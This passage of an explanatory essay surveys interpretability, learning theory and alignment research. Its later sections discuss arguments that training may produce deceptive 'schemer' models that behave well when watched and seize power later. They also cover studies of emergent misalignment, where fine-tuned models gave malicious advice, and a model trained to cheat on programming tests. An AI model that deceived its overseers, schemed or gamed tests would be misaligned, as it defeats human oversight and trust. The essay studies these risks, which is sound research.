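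A similar ambiguity affects circuits. Suppose a network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two neurons A and B that both copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so it always equals X. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
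|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit "B alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit "both" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. The last two columns rule out the other explanations, since only "both" predicts them correctly. Testing one neuron at a time would be even more misleading, because removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

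Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues think that most common questions in interpretability have no identifiable answer. They note that adding more kinds of intervention can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but not increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between these explanations.

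### Counting every explanation

For very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

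Researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. Even though this test used interventions, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

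As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem. Many of the circuits must be minor variations on each other, and with only four possible inputs, a neuron's activations can match several logical operations by chance. When the researchers trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to about four. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which may make them less ambiguous. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

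### Three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests.

At the first level of evidence, researchers observe that some activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse. This justifies saying that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

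On the second rung, researchers change a layer's activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that changing the layer changes refusal on the kinds of prompt they tested, but it doesn't yet show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.

The third rung concerns a single case. Someone has tricked the model into answering a particular request, and researchers ask which change would have made it refuse. They cannot answer this from averages. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals and left the other 80 responses unchanged, or it may have turned all 60 answers into refusals and all 40 refusals into answers.

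Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to a model's activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change and compare the outputs. Claims about meaning are harder to verify, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". To test that claim, a researcher has to know that the change added recognition of harm and nothing else. If harmful requests in the data also tend to be about weapons, for instance, the direction added to the activations may represent both harm and weapons.

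### From a part's effect to its role

Even when changing a part of a network reliably changes its behaviour, the effect does not reveal what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two inferences that researchers often merge. The first goes from finding information in a network to concluding that the network uses it, as in the experiments on tense. The second goes from finding that changing a part changes the behaviour (causal relevance) to concluding what operation the part performs (causal role).

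Their example for the second step is the zebra finch, a songbird. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, it immediately sings worse. But if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while, so the region isn't necessary for song. Suddenly silencing it apparently disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals.

Experiments on language models can mislead in the opposite direction. When researchers remove an attention component, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect understates what the component normally contributes.

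Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions that a rival account would not make. Suppose removing a component makes a model's verb forms less accurate. The component might carry the tense of earlier verbs forward, or it might support grammar in general. If it carries tense, replacing its activation with one from a past-tense sentence should shift the next verb into the past without changing whether it is singular or plural. The general-grammar account gives no reason to expect such a specific change.

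### When several explanations are true

One reply is that nobody should have expected a single explanation. Biologists can describe a neuron's firing as one step in a brain circuit, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore advise interpretability researchers to stop searching for the One True Decomposition. For example, if a longer list of autoencoder features splits a broad feature into narrow ones, this is a problem only for someone who assumes that one of the lists must be the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and intervene on the network for a given purpose.

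They also advise researchers to use behaviour as evidence more often, and not only to measure the effects of an intervention. Unusual mistakes and patterns of failure can suggest which mechanism to look for, as the output scores of the Clock and Pizza networks do.

This advice covers the choice between neurons, features and circuits, but not the case in the table above, where "A alone" and "B alone" explain the same behaviour at the same level and make contradictory predictions. Either explanation is good enough for predicting the output on ordinary inputs, but the choice matters to someone who wants to switch the behaviour off. Removing only A will fail, because B still works.

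### From one model to another

Even a correct explanation might apply only to the network it came from. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that it is unclear what counts as the same circuit in two models. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the third head to do the same job in both models. Two circuits could instead match in function, when they develop during training, approximate depth, connections to other components, or geometry.

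Trott studied when and at what depth attention heads learn to attend to the previous token, a very simple behavior. He examined nine training runs, with different random starting weights, for each of four sizes of Pythia. In nearly all of them, the behavior appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and more strongly. Its depth varied much more than its timing, especially between models of different sizes.

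Learning theorists would welcome the first result, because it is a regularity of training that does not depend on particular parts. It is also a favourable case, since all the models belong to one family and almost any language model would benefit from attending to the previous token. Trott measured only which tokens the components attended to, which does not show what they do with the information.

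### Claims that pass

Li and colleagues compared their probes of Othello-GPT with probes of an untrained network and also tested the board representation by intervening on it. It is therefore safe to claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. These experiments don't show that the network has only one way of getting from the board to a move, and it seems to have another in late positions.

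The account of modular addition is even stronger, because keeping only the five frequencies improved the network's performance and removing them destroyed it. In the two-neuron network, the explanation "A alone" would pass the first test but fail the second.

The evidence on tense is more mixed. Probes already did well on the initial word vectors, so their accuracy provides little evidence about what the layers add. In the steering experiments, adding the direction changes the tense of what the model writes, which supports a claim on the second rung. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment supports the same kind of claim about its feature, but it does not show whether another autoencoder would find that feature.

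Claims that something is absent are the hardest to defend. If a probe does not detect a piece of information, the network may still store it in a form that the probe cannot read, as Othello-GPT did with the colors of the discs. If removing a part has no effect, another part may be doing the same job.

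## How history, goals and institutions keep the fields apart

In 2018 and 2019, researchers in language processing reported that probes could appear to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers learned the same lesson about sparse autoencoders years later, when they compared them on trained and random models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, include the probe findings in a history of two communities that studied the same models with similar methods but for years hardly knew each other's work. If they are right, part of the distance between the fields has little to do with evidence.

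### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have published a survey or citation study that covers learning theory, interpretability and cognitive science together. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) came closest in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from papers at two leading language-processing conferences, and surveyed 138 people in that field. Most citations to papers on interpretability and analysis came from outside the specialty, and 60% of respondents outside it said it had given them research ideas. So the older tradition of model analysis is well connected within its own discipline. The study doesn't show how well it is connected to other fields, because the starting papers exclude machine-learning conferences, online forums and Anthropic's website, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. A quarter of the answers about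 what the specialty lacked mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding, which is close to what learning theorists think it lacks.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics with a method that would also suit the divide discussed here. Among authors with at least two papers on either subject, 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the sides. They sorted papers partly by keywords, which would be difficult here because researchers in all three fields use the words "representations" and "features" to mean different things.

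The only remaining sources are the researchers' own accounts. They are good evidence of where people met and what they thought of each other, but weak evidence of how typical those meetings and opinions were.

### Where the theorists came from

Learning theory is the oldest of these communities. Simon and colleagues trace it to the first mathematical models of neurons in the mid-twentieth century. Theorists began by asking which functions a simple network could represent, and only later turned to generalisation. Meanwhile, statistical physicists calculated how simple networks behave on average. The two traditions still meet separately: the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing has hosted much of the statistical work, while the physicists gather at places like Aspen and the Les Houches summer school.

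Learning mechanics comes mainly from the physicists' side. The AI company Imbue, which funds Jamie Simon's research, published an interview with Simon and Daniel Kunin alongside their paper. Kunin said that most of the fourteen authors had just finished their doctorates, and that the paper grew out of a week together in a cabin in the Berkshires. Both men work among neuroscientists at Berkeley and have seen how little they can measure in a brain. This may be one reason the two are so impressed that researchers can record everything in a neural network.

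Theory has a poor reputation among people who build models. In the same interview, Imbue's technology chief, Josh Albrecht, recalled that practitioners had come to see it as "kind of useless or pointless". Some critics wanted a different kind of theory. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a well-known talk, and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, objected. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and asked for simple experiments and theorems that a newcomer could learn from. Learning mechanics is fairly close to what he asked for.

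### Two groups that took language models apart

Researchers in language processing began publishing focused studies of what networks learn about grammar around 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 their main conference had a track for interpretability. They used probes, studied attention and looked for meaningful neurons.

Chris Olah came from computer vision, where researchers usually explained a classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered for its answer. Many researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency methods. He and his colleagues at OpenAI began publishing that work in the online journal *Distill* in 2020. Several of them then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. Researchers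 in language processing were already doing similar work, although the approach had been new in computer vision.

The people who joined the new interpretability community often came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many of the older researchers therefore did not know that the new community existed, and the newcomers could take their silence for lack of interest. When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, the older group complained in public. Jacob Andreas, of MIT, joked that it was the time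 of year "when we reinvent probing again".

By then "mechanistic" had acquired four meanings. Three studies of the kinds already described show how much the choice matters:

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Probing networks for tense | Erasing singular and plural from BERT | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Yes | Yes |
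| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around Olah and the safety forums | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, which helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". They explain one step of the prediction but not, for example, how the model detects that the text is repeating.

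The cultural sense of "mechanistic" sometimes overrode the technical ones. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that many of the older researchers later adopted the label, partly because students and funders were looking for it. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants.

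Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older tradition, and they sorted authors into communities by background and social network. They give strong evidence that people repeated earlier work, because they name the earlier papers, but their evidence about motives consists largely of social media posts and their own impressions. In 2026 Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, gave a friendlier account in which scattered communities increasingly converged under one name. They also include much earlier work in the field's history. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman did what would now pass for interpretability research, studying how the hidden activations of a small network changed as it read a sentence word by word.

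### Physics, biology and psychology

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues tried to give each field a place by comparing learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their comparison, interpretability connects the other two. Parts of this comparison had appeared earlier. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) quotes the physicist Bill Bialek, who described physics as partly "a search for principles that are simple and universal" and biology as partly "a celebration of the complexity and diversity of life".

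Simon and colleagues expect the fields to help each other. Theorists could work out when assumptions such as linear representability hold, and explain why circuits form during training. Interpretability researchers could find phenomena for theorists to explain, as they did with induction heads and the waves in modular addition. So far, most of their examples are of interpretability helping theory, and what they say about theory helping interpretability is mostly about the future.

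The physics comparison is also a little misleading. Physics explains what an animal's parts are made of, whereas learning mechanics is supposed to explain how a network's parts arose. In biology, the theory of evolution does that, and Simon and colleagues also compare learning mechanics to evolution, echoing an earlier essay by Saphra. This comparison seems better, and it makes the limits of such a theory easier to see, since someone who knows why animals evolved eyes still has to dissect one to find out how it works.

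### Chan's review and the replies

Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on modular addition, reviewed the paper in *Quick Paper Review* (2026). He thought it made a better case that there would be some theory than that the theory would be broad or useful. In his view, theorists had mostly explained known phenomena. He accepted µP, the rule for transferring settings from small models to large ones, as an exception, but thought people could also find such rules by experiment or with a toy model. Deep learning engineers had also told him that academic theory was not useful for large language models. He objected, too, that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. His review treated "psychology" as behavioural evaluations, which are only a small part of what cognitive scientists do.

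Chan and Simon disagree about how useful µP has been in practice. Simon told Imbue that the method saw a lot of use around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both may be partly right, since an engineer can use a scaling rule without caring about the theory behind it. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies rarely publish their full training recipes.

Chan next wrote about the random-label experiment and how it had damaged the older theory of generalisation. A researcher who works on mean-field theory replied with a thought experiment. Suppose people fear that the sun will destroy the Earth, and they have only the physics known before the Second World War. None of their tools explains the sun even approximately, yet physicists eventually explained it by continuing to improve those tools. Sparse autoencoders, infinite-width limits and toy tasks such as modular addition could be at a similar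 stage. On this view, a theory explains very little of what people observe until enough of it is in place.

Chan answered that the early physicists had known much more. They knew from spectral lines what the sun consists of, and E = mc² had pointed to its source of energy. They had related the masses of stars to their brightness and temperature, and they knew of two kinds of remnant the sun might leave. Chan compared scaling laws to the relations between mass and brightness and, loosely, infinite limits to the remnants. But learning theorists, he said, have hardly any equivalent of the first two discoveries, which would be an understanding of how training produces capable systems. The other researcher conceded that the history was oversimplified. Chan favoured investing much more in theory, but he thought a new approach should offer either a clear new insight, on the scale of relativity,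 or interesting experimental results. He credited singular learning theory with several such insights.

The comparison with the sun shows that a promising theory can look useless for a long time, but it does not settle much, because a hopeless theory would look useless too.

A few days after his review, Chan wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh. He had thought of µP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but on reading further he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through networks with random weights. Chan guessed that he had missed this work because it was called mean-field theory, a name it shared with another line of research he already knew. He now accepted that at least one theoretical tradition had made cumulative progress and correct predictions, and he planned to recommend it to newcomers who like mathematics. He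 still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalise or which features they learn. This is only one person's story, but it is a rare candid example of how an expert can overlook a neighbouring field.

Another commenter took theory's lack of practical results as a sign that the field may be missing a theory of data, since sophisticated work on the learning process still explains so little about leading models. The commenter argued that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody can derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks. Chan replied that what a system generalises also depends on the system, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He asked why a theory of data would be more useful than existing theories.

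Two earlier results suggest that a theory must account for both the data and the network. Changing only the labels determined whether Zhang's networks generalised, and adding a layer to Saxe's linear networks changed how they learned the same data. Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to include a theory of data, but they list it as an open problem.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak had doubted some years earlier that a full theory exists. His *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* compares fitting a statistical model with teaching mathematics to a student. The code that trains a network looks like model fitting, but much of what happens looks more like teaching. In classical statistics, for example, mixing data from two sources makes learning harder, whereas a student who practises algebra as well as calculus does not get worse at calculus.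 Networks that learn general-purpose representations also benefit from varied data. Barak concludes that different aspects of deep learning need different perspectives. Simon, by contrast, told Imbue that he expects the existing pockets of theory to combine into something like a comprehensive theory within a decade or so.

### Facts and priorities

Chan's change of mind helps show which part of this dispute is factual. When he learned more about the record of theory, he revised his opinion of it within days, but he did not change what he wanted from a theory, which includes help with understanding and auditing particular networks. Simon and colleagues don't claim that learning mechanics can do this alone. They argue that a useful theory, like a map, has to leave things out, while Chan thinks learning mechanics leaves out too much to count as *the* theory of deep learning, and no experiment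 could settle that disagreement.

Mosbach and colleagues found a similar difference in their survey. Many respondents questioned whether impact was the right measure of interpretability research, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others in the field now judge the research by its uses. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on practical test tasks. Interpretability researchers also hear much the same complaints as theorists. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes the usual responses to their work as ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

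A good test would be whether theorists can predict a mechanism in a network before anyone reverse-engineers that network. In modular addition, researchers found the mechanism first and the theorems came later. If theorists could predict a mechanism in a language model before anyone found it, Chan's main objection would be much weaker.

For now, most of the disagreement seems to be about which questions are worth working on, and that depends partly on how soon people expect dangerous AI systems. Simon and colleagues hope to solve their list of open problems in the next decade. Anthropic's interpretability team has been choosing work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon could accept every theorem in learning mechanics and still work on something else.

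## Alignment: predicting what training will produce

Developers try to align a model mainly by training it on behaviour they approve of. Many different networks would behave that way on the training data but differently elsewhere, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations. If researchers knew which of these networks training tends to reach, they could predict before a training run whether it would produce the intended aims. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will one day provide this foundation for AI safety. Meanwhile, people have argued from what little is known about inductive bias and reached opposite conclusions.

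### The case for expecting deception

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that training will by default produce models that only appear aligned. Such a model behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned, so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument has five premises:

1. Future training will be so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it understands the world, including its own training and what its developers want.
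2. With that understanding, a model can do equally well in training whether it has the intended goal or pretends to have it.
3. A model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Honest and deceptive models need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ only in their goals.
4. What developers want is complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
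5. Training favours models that take little information to specify.

If all five steps hold, training will tend to produce deceptive models. The last steps can rest on a counting argument, that far more goals lead to deception than to honesty, or on a simplicity argument, that the shortest deceptive goal is shorter than any honest one. An honest model could save space by storing a pointer to what people want instead of the full details. Hubinger thinks getting the pointer right is also hard, and compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.

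Deceptive models have to do extra reasoning each time they act, so a preference for fast computation would count against them. Hubinger doubts that this preference will help much, because networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to do badly on new data, which gives developers good reason to use larger ones.

The argument so far assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger gives another version for the case where the route matters. In this version, a model picks up rough goals early in training, such as collecting the coins in the current game. Once it understands how it is being trained, a small change that extends its goal to all future coins will also make it behave perfectly, since good behaviour now protects its chance of getting coins later. After that, its behaviour contains no errors that would lead training to correct the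 goal.

Hubinger admits that inductive biases are poorly understood and that real models will be messier than this picture. The size of the bias is also unknown. If it is 10 bits, the odds against an honest model are about 1,000 to 1, and a modest change to training might overcome the bias. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls deceptive models "schemers", prefers a looser version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

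### The same argument about overfitting

In reply, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning implies neural networks should never generalise. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that merely fits its training data can give any answers there, so there are far more ways to fit the training data without generalising.

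In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. The network generalised, even though only a tiny share of the functions that fit those 992 examples get even half of the other problems right. That share is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

Some networks fail to generalise. Tom Goldstein and others trained a classifier with an added reward for doing badly on other data. It fitted its training examples almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones, where an ordinary network got 98.5% right. The bad networks often had weights close to those of good networks, but ordinary training did not produce the bad ones.

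Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when one has no reason to favour any of them. The results of this rule depend on how one divides the possibilities. If one divides the ways a die can come to rest into face, edge and corner, the rule makes all three equally likely, but nobody expects a die to land on a corner as often as on a face.

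### Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger and others replied that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose, for example, that a network's weights contain 20 bits. A general rule takes up 5 of them and the other 15 make no difference, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings compute that one rule. Memorising the training data takes 12 bits and the other 8 determine the answers to new questions, so 2⁸ = 256 settings memorise the data, each computing a different function. There are then 256 memorising functions and only one general rule, but 128 times as many settings compute the rule as memorise the data. Singular learning theory similarly measures the volume of good weight settings.

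So a counting argument can imply both that networks generalise and that they will have bad goals. In a later comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes imagines a program that contains the line "The goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next. The program is short, but very few of the possible bit sequences would spell out the goal its developers intended.

Another commenter asked why the number of possible goals still matters if simplicity decides which ones are likely. They gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also described a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in about 2% of training games was enough to fix this,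 although countless strange strategies would also have fitted those games. Byrnes answered that the agent could not have schemed, so nothing made a wrong goal as successful in training as the right one.

Both points seem correct. The overfitting parody shows that the simplest counting argument fails, and the coin experiment suggests that training often produces the intended goal in systems that cannot deceive. But neither provides much evidence about systems that can deceive. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) returned to the dispute two years later, still without a measurement of how much of weight space honest and deceptive models occupy.

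Belrose also rejects the idea that training favours whatever function has the shortest program. Networks have other biases, such as one towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes. Belrose and Pope think this bias makes scheming less likely, because a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that nobody is watching. But the bias can't be very strong, since changing one word of a request often makes a language model refuse instead of answer.

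### Does a network have a goal to count?

The premise that a model has a separate goal depends most on what one thinks a trained network is. If the goal is a part of the network, one can ask how many bits it takes to describe and imagine swapping it for another. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our word for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. On this view, training doesn't select a goal, so counting goals makes little sense.

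They add that a general machine for pursuing any goal would be inefficient, since it would have to keep information useless for its current task. Even a network with an explicit objective might not pursue it in the way people fear. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered vastly more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all operations.

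Interpretability researchers can test part of this premise. Othello-GPT has something like a world model, a record of the board that its later layers use. But its training only required it to list legal moves, so it provides no evidence about how a network trained to win would represent that goal. The local rules that update its board look more like a collection of separate heuristics than a general procedure.

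Even if reductionism is right and a model's goal is only a pattern in its behaviour, a model that behaves well under observation and seizes power when nobody is watching would be just as dangerous. Belrose accepts that some AI systems will be well described as having goals, but the reductionist view removes a reason to expect that dangerous pattern. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because they rely on the same poorly understood inductive biases as Hubinger.

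### How data shapes the solution

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that does not require a model to deceive anyone. It argues that patterns in the data shape the structures inside a network, and that these structures determine how the network behaves in new situations. Most alignment methods change only the data, for example by adding human ratings, so developers are programming the network indirectly without knowing how the data affects its structure. The paper's co-authors include the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and several of them work on singular learning theory.

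Their most precise point is that perfect data might not be enough. Suppose the data really do single out the aligned solution as the one with the lowest loss, but a simpler, misaligned solution does almost as well. A Bayesian learner weighs loss against complexity, and with n examples it prefers the simpler solution as long as

n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

where λ is the learning coefficient. If the simpler solution's λ is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.01 per example, the learner prefers it until it has seen about 9,100 examples. If the loss is higher by only 0.001, perhaps because the two solutions differ only in rare situations, it takes about 117,000. The rarer the situations in which a misaligned model gives itself away, the longer it can survive.

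There is some evidence that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner here, although it isn't one. Liam Carroll and others trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. Researchers have also observed small language models learning in stages, starting with common pairs of tokens, then longer sequences, then how to match nested brackets.

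These measurements support the claim that networks pass from simple solutions to complicated ones. None of them compares an aligned solution with a misaligned one, and in Carroll's experiment the simple solution generalised better. Simplicity could therefore help or hurt alignment, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simple one, and nobody has measured whether it is.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers also built steam engines without a theory, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures. They admit that the understanding they want may be unattainable.

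### Emergent misalignment

Proponents of all these views have a surprising result to explain. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security holes. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

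*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers asked each model 44 questions of this kind and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

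Measured rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the open model Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers 18–39% of the time after training on harmful text, compared with 6% for a coding version trained on insecure code. The coding version was also incoherent 33% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the versions trained on harmful text. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change the rate substantially, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

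### Why bad advice spreads

Anna Soligo and others argue that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn to behave badly in only one area. *Follow the Gradient* summarises their finding that models trained on different bad data converge on a shared direction for general misalignment, and that this broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. If they are right, it should be difficult to train a model to do the bad task equally well while keeping it good in other respects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 ways of varying the learning rate, and none achieved this. They tested only one model on one subject, and other changes to training might work better.

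Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

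This evidence satisfies two of Harding's criteria, information and use, at least for these questions. Autoencoder features can depend on random starting weights, so it also helps that Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But a single feature doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that different bad data led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of the models. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, other features became less active after fine-tuning, and restoring some of them made the models behave better again.

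A third explanation is that the model adopts a character it knows from its training text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to their features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The teaching control fits this explanation well, because a helpful teacher might write insecure code on request, but someone who slips it into a stranger's program probably has bad intentions. Suppose the odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a benign one to write each example. After 10 examples the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1. When the user asks for insecure code, the examples are not evidence of malice, so the odds stay the same.

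The calculation shows why narrow data could have a broad effect, but gradient descent does not simply add up evidence in this way. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misalignment to 0.1%. A Bayesian learner would need roughly as much evidence to reverse the change as it took to cause it.

These three explanations mostly answer different questions: why training reaches the broad solution, what changes in the network, and where the behaviour came from. A model could easily become generally bad because it already has a feature for villains, which it learned from stories. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a more direct rival explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the alignment produced by earlier training. That doesn't easily explain an experiment in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned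 a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning may still wear away some alignment, since that version had also learned to be helpful and the features that OpenAI restored belong to the assistant's usual character.

None of these explanations predicted emergent misalignment. Betley and others discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which also doubts that explanations developed on particular datasets will hold for others. Since then, the persona account has had the best record. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive on other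 tests. The researchers chose this feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so it could easily miss a different kind of problem.

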